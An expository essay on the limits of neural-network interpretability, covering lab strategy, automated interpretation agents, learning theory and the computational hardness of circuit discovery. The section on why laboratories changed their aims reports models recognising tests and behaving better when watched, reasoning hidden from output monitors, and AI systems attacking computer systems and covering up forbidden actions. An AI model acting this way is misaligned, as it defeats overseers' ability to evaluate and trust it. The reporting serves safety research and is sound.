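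General claims are easier to make about a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues could plot how each feature responds to every two-digit addition problem, and they used the weights to explain how the model adds small numbers in general. They could list all the inputs, as with addition modulo 113, but this is impossible for most of what people ask a language model to do.

### Why the laboratories changed their aims

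By the end of 2025 some of the people who had hoped for a complete explanation no longer expected one soon. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems. Nanda had also led the work on modular addition. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". The team is more cautious in its post, describing near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach but not ruling out that it could work with more time and investment.

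One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. It had measured progress by how accurately a few features could reproduce a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score implied about understanding the model. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier using a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was largely false.

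Another reason was that partial understanding had proved useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. After Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this without knowing how the model recognises a test, so they gained some control over its behaviour without a compact explanation of it.

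Anthropic changed its priorities over the following year. One reason, Lindsey writes, is that models now do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so people who monitor them by reading their output may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know now what a model was "thinking" at the time. A complete account has also proved hard to obtain, while translating activations into ordinary language has gone better.

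*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. It consists of two copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it, then checked these cases with other methods. The descriptions are easy to read, but producing them relies on two more large networks, and nobody has fully explained those networks either.

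*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the translator may describe thoughts the model never had. More broadly, it argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler techniques on a practical task, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post makes the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

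These objections have some force, but the laboratories changed their aim because they expect powerful models soon and think partial methods are more likely to help in time. That decision does not depend on full explanation being impossible, so it is better evidence about how fast the work is likely to go than about whether language models have compact explanations.

### Handing the analysis to AI agents

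Cammarata still thinks that researchers should try to explain the network itself, and that readable neurons let them go straight to studying how the neurons relate. Cammarata reports mostly understanding the improved version of InceptionV1, and calls it the first non-trivial network to be understood this well. It only classifies pictures, so it is much easier to explain than a language model. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work.

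Cammarata proposes to run the experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the work. Labour is now a serious constraint. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph broadly, and longer to test that understanding. A thousand prompts would take at least 1,000 hours, and at their success rate about 750 of the graphs would give no satisfying account. Agents could work on all the graphs at once and try many more experiments on the difficult ones.

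Parts of this already work. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates the interpretation of attribution graphs, so far only for short factual prompts in a model with about two billion weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their translator and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data used to misalign the model.

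Heumann's decompilation agents invented parts of the original game's logic, and the reviewing agent often accepted these inventions, until the agents had to match the game byte for byte. Explanations of neural networks could go wrong in the same way, because they have no equally decisive check. Many incompatible circuits can reproduce a model's answers, so matching those answers is not enough. An agent that searches through more candidate explanations is also more likely to find a wrong one that happens to fit.

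Researchers could make the check stricter by keeping some prompts and interventions secret and accepting an explanation only if it predicts their results. They could also give the agent a randomised network without telling it, and see how often it still returns a convincing explanation. Both tests are easy to run when all the weights are available. But an agent might pass them with an account that runs to thousands of pages, since Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers seem to require enormous graphs. Such an account could help other programs predict or control the model, but it would be little easier for a person to read than the weights.

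## Explaining the training instead of the trained network

If an accurate account of a language model would run to thousands of pages, it may be easier to explain the process that produced the model. Lillicrap and Kording argued for this in 2019, noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies how the neurons connect, which loss to reduce and how to adjust the weights. Students can learn this in a course, and engineers can adapt it to other tasks. Someone with only the trained weights could do little with them except the original task.

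Lillicrap and Kording think the weights are hard to summarise because most of the information in them comes from the world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general principle implies these facts, so any system that knows them has to store them. Go is similar, unlike tic-tac-toe, because a player who knows a small number of rules for playing well could still improve a lot by learning more. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns instead of how it works. The genome contains at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant, so at least the inherited part of the brain's recipe has a limited length.

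### Short recipes and long explanations

A description of how a network was trained is short only if it leaves out the data. Llama-3.1-8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens, almost 2,000 for each of its weights, and the training code alone contains no information about balloons.

Go is an awkward example for this argument because a Go network does not need outside data. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing millions of games against itself. A short program can supply everything needed to regenerate its weights: the rules of Go, the training code and the random numbers used in training. The network therefore has a short description, so it is highly compressible. But a short description of how to produce a system does not always explain its behaviour compactly. To find out from AlphaGo Zero's short description why it prefers one move to another, we would have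 to repeat the training and then examine the result. Rule 30 also fits on one line, and nobody knows a quick way to work out what it will do.

A long explanation can still be usable. Nobody can reduce an encyclopedia to a page, because most of its facts do not follow from one another. But someone who wants to know about balloons can read just the entry on them, and an editor can correct that entry without changing the others. The smallest networks for classifying photographs that Lillicrap and Kording mention have about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which would fill fewer pages than many encyclopedias. These numbers are hard to interpret because a typical one affects many answers and means little by itself.

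The balloon argument shows that a full explanation of a network that has learned a lot has to be long. The explanation could still be organised like an encyclopedia if what the network has learned divides into parts that make sense separately. Short descriptions have worked for single neurons, which suggests that some of it does, although the crowded connections between neurons are less encouraging.

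Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, also thinks that shorter descriptions of trained networks may exist. One study found that up to 95 per cent of a network's weights could be guessed from the other 5 per cent. Even then, a network with 60 million weights would have 3 million left to explain. Lindsay also suggests replacing the training images with a summary of their statistics, which would shorten the part of the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording consider incompressible.

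### Deep linear networks

For a few kinds of network, theorists have a formula that gives the network's state at any time in training without running the steps in between. Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived one for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). These networks have several layers, but their neurons only multiply and add, without the rule that replaces negative totals with zero.

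The smallest example has two weights in a row, a and b, so it multiplies its input by u = ab. Suppose the right multiplier is s, the loss is half the squared error, and the inputs have an average square of 1. Training then changes a at a rate of b(s − u), and b at a rate of a(s − u). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The left-hand side is the speed at which u changes. It starts low because how fast each weight changes depends on the size of the other, and both start small. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s.

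A larger linear network can behave like many of these small ones side by side if its starting weights are suitably arranged and its inputs are uncorrelated. Each pattern that links inputs to outputs in the data has its own u and strength s. In data about living things, the strongest pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned if the two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at u = 0.001.

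| Time | Strong pattern (s = 3) | Weak pattern (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network learns the two patterns one after the other, with a pause in between. A single-layer network would learn both at the same rate, reaching 63 per cent at time 1, so the pause comes from the extra layer. Saxe and colleagues note that ordinary networks also have long plateaus followed by rapid improvement.

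However, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that a deep linear network can represent only linear relationships, no matter how many layers it has. For example, it cannot learn to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when either input alone is 1, it must output 2 when both are 1.

### Very wide networks

Another solvable case keeps the nonlinear neurons but puts very many of them in each layer. In the usual version of the theory, the output is a sum over N neurons divided by √N. Training can change the output by 1 by moving each weight only about 1/√N, because the small changes add up. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 1 per cent of a typical weight. When N is very large, the weights hardly move, and the effect of each weight on the output stays almost the same throughout training.

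The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly training on input x′ changes the output for input x. To calculate it, we multiply each weight's effect on the first output by its effect on the second, and add up the products. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that K stays constant during training when the layers are infinitely wide. With a squared-error loss, the output f(x) then follows a linear equation:

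df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, whose correct answers are yᵢ.

Suppose there are two training examples, with correct answers 1 and 0, and the network starts by answering 0 to everything. Let K be 1 between each example and itself, and 0.5 between the two. At time 1 the answers are 0.59 and 0.19. The second answer is worse than at the start because training on the first example pulled it upwards. By time 5 the answers are 0.96 and 0.04. For a new input with K = 0.8 to the first example and 0.2 to the second, the fully trained network will answer 0.93, which we can calculate without training anything. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that such a calculation gives the predictions of fully trained networks of a standard type, if they are wide enough.

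The theory leaves out how hidden neurons come to detect features, the part of learning that interpretability researchers care about most. Since the weights hardly move, the hidden neurons keep the random responses they started with, and none becomes a detector for ships or the Titanic. Real networks can also do more than the theory predicts. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) cites simple functions that finite-width networks can learn efficiently but the kernel method cannot.

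Whether an actual network behaves this way depends partly on the scale of its output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. With the larger network's output multiplied by 30, training reduced the loss but barely changed the weights. When the multiplier was 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around those of the three neurons. Very wide networks can also learn such features if their output is a sum divided by N instead of √N. Theorists then use mean-field equations to follow the whole population of neurons, but these are harder to solve.

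### Predictions for realistic networks

Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is its complexity. In their view, nothing about the process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step of training. Simon and colleagues do not expect to predict all of those weights, and instead look for laws about totals and averages, as physicists do for gases.

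One such law concerns the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose the loss is ½hw², where w is a weight and h is the curvature. One step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, that factor is −0.5, so w shrinks towards the minimum at 0. With h = 25 it is −1.5, and w swings further away each time. So w converges only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train a typical network on all its data at once, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near it. Simon and colleagues describe 2025 work that models the weights' path as smooth motion plus a penalty on curvature, and closely matches experiments on realistic networks. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the curvature rises.

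Theory also has practical uses. The analysis of very wide networks shows how to scale the learning rate with width, so engineers can find a good value on a small model and use it on a large one. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the loss curves of well-tuned models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling. They differed less than the curves from two runs of the same model with different random seeds.

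One theory predicts how fast a language model improves with more data. Engineers had known for years that the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, but they had to train models to measure the exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which is roughly as n^(−β). The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. When the model sees n preceding tokens, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is proportional to n^(−γ).

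A sample of P tokens has random noise of about 1/√P in its correlations. Correlations between tokens n apart shrink as n^(−β), so the model can detect them only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of all the text within that distance, the part of its loss that more data could remove is proportional to n^(−γ), or P^(−γ/(2β)). With round values of β = 1 and γ = 0.3, a hundred times more data lets the model use text ten times further back and halves this part of the loss.

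The predicted exponent, which used no parameters fitted to the loss curves, closely matched experiments with two types of transformer on two datasets, children's stories and Wikipedia articles. But Cagnetta and colleagues needed trained models to estimate γ, since counting every long sequence of tokens is impossible. They also tested only cases in which data, rather than model size or computing power, limited performance. Within those limits, two numbers can replace the whole dataset for predicting the exponent, much as Lindsay had hoped for images, but they don't help predict what the model will say about balloons.

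### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is more ambitious, because it is meant to predict which solution a network will learn. It starts from the observation that many different weights can give the same outputs. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is (u + v)². Every pair that adds up to zero has zero loss, and the pairs with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2). If the loss were u² + v², only one pair would have zero loss, and the pairs with a loss below ε would form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. The exponent, 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc, is the local learning coefficient, λ. A lower λ means that more of the nearby settings work almost equally well, and such a solution is considered simpler in the theory.

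With n training examples, the theory gives each solution a score of roughly n times its average loss plus λ ln n, and predicts the solution with the lowest score. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.1 lower than solution A, but its λ is 10 higher. With 100 examples, B's lower loss reduces its score by 10 relative to A's, but its greater complexity adds 46, so the theory predicts A. Beyond about 650 examples, it predicts B. The theory can therefore explain why a learner might switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one. When two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one always has the lower score, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to networks that first memorise and later generalise, and derives λ exactly for some small ones.

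These results describe an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights at once. Ordinary training follows a single path and might never reach the solution the ideal learner favors, so researchers have to check how well the theory describes ordinary training.

The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. Changes in λ have marked stages of learning in small transformers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) was the first to compare λ with an independently identified circuit in a pretrained language model. The study used Pythia-1B, an open model with 154 saved versions from its training, and the task of choosing the right closing bracket. The researchers first found the circuit by intervening on the model, then measured how tightly the task constrained the weights of each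 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and layers of neurons).

A component that matters more for the task should have less freedom. Between successive saved versions of the model, changes in the curvature around a component's weights did correlate with changes in its causal importance, typically at 0.51. But this was largely a trend shared by the whole model, and curvature is a standard measure that doesn't require singular learning theory. A measure closer to λ was more specific to individual components, but did not track the growth of those already in the circuit. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating λ moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. Some earlier estimates for large models may therefore describe a wide region around the network more than the network itself.

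### Is learning itself opaque?

Stein and Raidl doubt that training is much easier to understand than its result. They accept that the learning algorithm describes the process perfectly. Their argument is that training is a complex system in the same sense as the weather or an ecosystem, for three reasons:

- It is sensitive to how the weights start out. In one experiment, changing the range of the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points.
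- It involves feedback. The adjustment to each weight depends on all the other weights, which are changing too.
- It depends on the data and their order. In another experiment, an invisible change to one training image reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

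These properties make training harder to understand, but none rules out a theory. The two weights in the small linear network also feed back on each other, but their equation has an exact solution. The starting-weights example concerns the distribution engineers draw the weights from, not their exact values, and theorists can now explain much of the effect of that distribution's scale. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula describes one way training depends on data. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that coarse-graining might help, and mention in a footnote that ecologists can describe the sizes of predator and prey populations without following each animal.

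Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) reported stronger evidence of sensitivity in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained two copies of an image network with the same data in the same order, after slightly changing the starting weights of one. Changing a single weight was enough to make the copies end up at different solutions. The loss rose sharply along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, and reordering the neurons to make the networks match as closely as possible did not remove this barrier. The same small change had much less effect when made after only 0.5 per cent of the training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found an early chaotic phase, using a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷.

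### Regular totals and irregular details

In a gas, a tiny change to one molecule's path soon alters the paths of all the others, but the pressure stays the same. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) shows that language models can also be sensitive in their details but regular overall. It compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting weights and the arrangement of the data, and they reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with sudden jumps in their loss.

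The individual answers were much less consistent. On multiple-choice tests, the agreement between two models of the same size was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each question has four equally popular answers, this means that the models chose the same answer only about 62 per cent of the time. A theory that predicted their accuracy perfectly would still not tell us which questions a particular model gets wrong. (The largest models in the study had 410 million weights, and bigger ones may agree more.)

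The theory of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass has the same limitation, because it cannot predict which spins are +1 in a particular sample. Similarly, a theory of training might explain why networks that learn modular addition use waves. But the frequencies differ from run to run, so finding out which ones a network uses requires looking at its weights.

Training theories therefore can't replace the study of trained networks, although Lillicrap and Kording's argument might suggest that they can. Researchers can use these theories to decide what to look for and to predict which features most networks of a certain kind should share. Simon and colleagues compare their work to physics and the study of mechanisms inside networks to biology, and expect their theory to be too low-level to explain what those mechanisms mean. They also hope it will do for trained networks what evolution does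 for biology. Evolution compactly explains how organs arise, but William Harvey worked out how blood circulates by dissecting animals and experimenting on them, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

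## What makes a large system analysable

William Harvey could work out how blood circulates without understanding digestion, because the heart does much the same job whatever the stomach is doing. Researchers can't study every system one part at a time, and whether they can matters more than the system's size. Physicists can explain a litre of air, with more than 10²² molecules, much better than biologists can explain a worm with 302 neurons.

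| System | What researchers have recorded | What they still can't explain | Main cause of opacity | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Pressure, volume and temperature, but not the molecules | Little about its pressure | Not opaque | Exchangeable, nearly independent parts |
| Ising magnet | Everything | Why there is no exact formula in three dimensions | Not opaque | Exchangeable parts, separation of scales |
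| Spin glass | Every coupling, in simulated samples | How to find one large sample's lowest-energy state | Methods | Known statistics of the couplings |
| Worm | Wiring, and responses to single neurons | Most of what the head circuits do | Measurements, perhaps also methods | A few simple, separate circuits |
| Fly motion detectors | Wiring | The properties of individual cells | Measurements | Repeated columns |
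| 6502 processor | Every transistor and wire | Nothing for engineers, nearly everything for the neuroscience methods | Methods | Layers and modules |
| Thompson's evolved circuit | All 1,800 settings | How it senses the length of a pulse | Measurements | Small size, a single task |
| Yeast genes | Most pairs, a few triples | Most higher-order interactions | Measurements | Most pairs do not interact |
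| A few sites in a protein | Nearly every combination | Rare variants that break the pattern | Methods, until researchers fitted a curve | Low interaction order |
| Rule 110 | The complete rule | How to predict it quickly | Methods | Coarse-graining, for some questions |
| Network adding modulo 113 | Every weight and every input | Some steps in the middle | Methods, now mostly found | Symmetry |
| Language models | Every weight, and any activation | How neurons combine to produce most answers | Methods | Many readable neurons |

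For the proteins and the modular-addition network, researchers found a better method without taking new measurements. The spin glass and Rule 110 may be different, because theorems suggest that no fast general method can answer some questions about them.

### Avoiding a list of every state

A system of n on-off parts has 2ⁿ states, and a useful theory has to avoid going through them one by one. If the parts are exchangeable, it is enough to know how many are on. A thousand parts then have 1,001 relevant states instead of about 10³⁰¹.

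This saving shrinks as the parts become more varied. If the thousand parts come in ten types of a hundred each, there are 101¹⁰ combinations of counts, or about 10²⁰. If the worm's neurons formed 151 interchangeable pairs, the number of states would fall only from about 10⁹¹ to 10⁷².

Exchangeability is a kind of symmetry, a change to a system that leaves its behaviour the same. The network that adds modulo 113 has another kind, which groups its 12,769 inputs by their 113 possible answers. But someone has to notice a symmetry before it can help with analysis, and a system that stores many unrelated facts may have very little symmetry.

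Low interaction order makes the description shorter, because most terms of the full expansion drop out. But a short description does not guarantee quick answers, as Barahona's result on spin glasses shows.

Separation of scales lets researchers replace fast or small details with averages. An air molecule collides with others several million times during one cycle of a 1-kilohertz tone, so researchers can model sound using pressure without tracking individual collisions. Language has no gap between scales, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a page.

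### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. An observer can therefore predict the next hour by studying each room separately, and the next few days using only the average temperature of each room.

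Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through a few totals or averages.

Suppose a hundred on-off parts form ten groups of ten, and each group affects the overall result only through one on-off summary. We can describe each group in a table of 1,024 rows and combine the ten summaries in another table of the same size. The eleven tables have 11,264 rows in total, while a single table for all hundred parts would have about 10³⁰. Each group's table is short enough to check however its parts interact, even if they interact like the coin-toss box.

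The 6502 is close to this ideal because its designers wanted it to be. In the densely connected circuits of the worm's head, it is not obvious where to draw the boundaries.

### When sparse connections help

A large system is also easier to analyse if each part interacts with only a few others, but how much easier depends on how the connections are arranged. A number called the treewidth measures how well the arrangement suits exact inference, which means calculating exact probabilities, such as the probability that a particular part is on.

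One method is to remove the variables one at a time, as in the renormalization of the Ising chain. Before removing a variable, we make a table of how it affects its remaining neighbours, with a row for each combination of their values. Removing it also links those neighbours to one another, so later tables can be larger. The treewidth w is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when we remove it, provided we choose the best possible order. For n on-off variables, the cost is about

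n × 2ʷ

In a chain, we can remove variables starting from one end, so each has only one neighbour when we remove it. In a graph that links each of n variables to every other, the first variable we remove has n − 1 neighbours. The table shows how much computation this takes for 100 variables.

| Arrangement | Treewidth | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 200 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 10 | 102,400 |
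| Every variable linked to every other | 99 | 6 × 10³¹ |

At a billion steps per second, the chain takes less than a microsecond and the dense graph takes about two million billion years. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) advises researchers to check the treewidth before resorting to approximations, because treewidth, rather than the number of variables, limits exact methods.

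The adder in the 6502 has a high interaction order but a low treewidth. Suppose we want to know how often two random eight-digit binary numbers produce a final carry. There are 65,536 pairs of numbers, but each column affects the next only through its carry. A column produces a carry if both digits are 1, which has probability ¼. It also produces one if exactly one digit is 1 and a carry comes in, which has probability ½ times that of the incoming carry. With no carry into the first column, the probability of a carry out is 0.25 after the first column, 0.375 after the second and 0.498 after the eighth.

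A system with few connections per variable can still be hard to analyse. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) reports that in random graphs with more than a certain number of connections per variable, the treewidth almost always grows in proportion to the number of variables. Each variable may have only a few neighbours, but they are spread across the whole graph, so the tables soon become enormous.

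*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) argues that low treewidth is the only property of a graph that guarantees fast exact inference whatever the interactions are. Inference can still be fast on a graph with high treewidth if the interactions are special. For example, fast algorithms can find the ground states of planar spin glasses, which have high treewidth, if there is no external magnetic field.

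Approximation can also help. Exact inference on a cube of 1,000 spins, done one slice of 100 spins at a time, would take about 10³³ steps. Yet physicists have used random sampling to locate the transition point of the three-dimensional Ising model to eight significant figures.

A language model's answer to one prompt is easy to calculate, because every step runs forwards. It is difficult to answer questions about all possible prompts, such as whether any of them would produce a certain answer. Llama-3.1-8B passes 4,096 numbers for each token from one layer to the next. Even if each number had only two possible values, a table of the combinations for one token would have about 10¹²³³ rows.

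### The difficulty of finding circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find different kinds of circuit in a neural network. It uses multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks of neurons that also form part of transformers.

One problem is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that still gives the network's answer on one input when all the other neurons are off. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check, in this case by running only those neurons on the input.

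The problem becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. With 100 on-off inputs there are about 10³⁰ cases, so there is probably no fast way even to check a proposed circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on a test dataset but fail elsewhere.

Even small circuits are hard to find. To find ten neurons among 1,000 by trying every group, we would have to test about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. Some problems have algorithms whose running time grows explosively only with the size of the solution. Here, such an algorithm might take 2¹⁰ × 1,000² steps, or about a billion. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding these circuits is W[1]-hard, even in networks with few layers, which is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, they also ruled out several kinds of guaranteed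 approximation.

Other questions can be answered quickly, such as which neurons respond to every example of one concept and to no example of another. This fits with work on language models, where researchers have made more progress on describing single neurons than on finding circuits.

A quasi-minimal circuit is also easy to find. It is a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron we know it needs. A widely used program for finding circuits removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this program is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but is unlikely to find the smallest circuits that work. The circuits it finds can be useful, but they may include many unnecessary neurons.

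### Ramaswamy's bound on experiments

Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asks similar questions about animals. He imagines an experimenter who knows the connectome, can stimulate or silence any set of neurons, and can record all of them while the animal performs a task. The paper lists six questions that someone with a comprehensive understanding should be able to answer quickly, such as which k neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, and which neurons are always necessary for it.

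The proof builds a nervous system out of CLIQUE, an NP-complete problem. The problem is to determine whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. Each person becomes a neuron, and neurons are connected in both directions if the people they represent know each other. A sensory neuron makes all these neurons fire once. A neuron fires again only if at least k − 1 others send it signals. The motor neuron produces the behaviour if all the neurons fire together, or if k of them fire twice.

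Suppose that the experimenter silences all but k of the neurons between the sensory and motor neurons. The behaviour survives only if each of the k connects to all the others, so that they can all fire again. A quick general method for finding such a set would therefore solve CLIQUE quickly. Ramaswamy points out that this remains true even if the experimenter has an exact simulation of the nervous system. The experimenter would then have nothing left to measure but would still lack a quick method for finding the set.

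Ramaswamy goes too far in concluding that the number of experiments must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of neurons unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P and NP differ, no method can always solve these problems in polynomial time, but the time needed could grow at a rate between polynomial and exponential. With n = 302 neurons, for example, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10²⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10⁹¹. The proof also applies to the total work, including the calculations needed to choose each experiment, so it does not rule out a method that needs few experiments but a great deal of computation.

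Even far fewer experiments could be too many for a single animal. Most of the animals Ramaswamy considered have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A human has about 86 billion neurons and lives for roughly 2.5 billion seconds, which isn't enough time to test each neuron once at one test per second. Worm researchers can partly avoid this limit by breeding as many nearly identical worms as they like.

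Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes few experiments. We can list the neurons in any order and use repeated halving to find how many we can silence from the start of the list before the behaviour fails. Ramaswamy estimates that this would take about 40 experiments for 100 billion neurons. The resulting circuit might still contain billions of neurons that the behaviour does not need.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that finding circuits in biological networks remains computationally hard even after many other obstacles are removed, and that finding even approximate solutions is intractable in general.

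### What the refutation in October 2026 changed

The NP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The W[1]-hardness results depend on a stronger assumption, which is also unproved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was stronger still. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting on-off variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis was that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the algorithm does not give similar improvements for all NP problems. The refutation removes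 the support for many other results but doesn't make them false.

The claim that CLIQUE takes exponential time was one of these results, so it can no longer support Ramaswamy's exponential bound. Some results about treewidth have also lost their support. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag) had used the hypothesis to argue that general methods of exact inference can be efficient only when the treewidth is small. *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal* (Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, 2010) had used a stronger version to show that no algorithm could reduce the 2 in 2ʷ for Max-Cut, which is equivalent to finding certain spin-glass ground states. The formula n × 2ʷ still gives the running time of the known method, but there is now less reason to think that a much faster one is impossible.

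Theorists are already adapting to the new 3-SAT algorithms. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) still uses W[1]-hardness, and it supports a separate limit on running time by showing that beating that limit would require an even faster 3-SAT algorithm than the new ones.

OpenAI's new algorithm has made no practical difference so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

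### Worst cases and real cases

An NP-hardness proof shows that some cases of a problem are hard if P and NP differ, but these may not include the cases people care about. Companies routinely solve large satisfiability problems because they have structure that solvers can exploit. Wietheger (2026), in *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time*, notes that satisfiability takes linear time when the treewidth has a fixed limit, although the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into satisfiability problems so that researchers can use satisfiability solvers on them.

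Ramaswamy's hard nervous systems are also artificial, built to encode CLIQUE. But they look simple, and Ramaswamy argues that circuits with more complicated functions are likely to be at least as hard to analyse. This is plausible but not a proof, because an animal's circuits could be complicated in ways that are easier to analyse.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point to experiments in which existing methods found conflicting circuits, or circuits that did not reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures justify caution, but they do not show that the search itself is hard. Different methods could also find different circuits because a network contains many valid ones, as Méloux and colleagues found.

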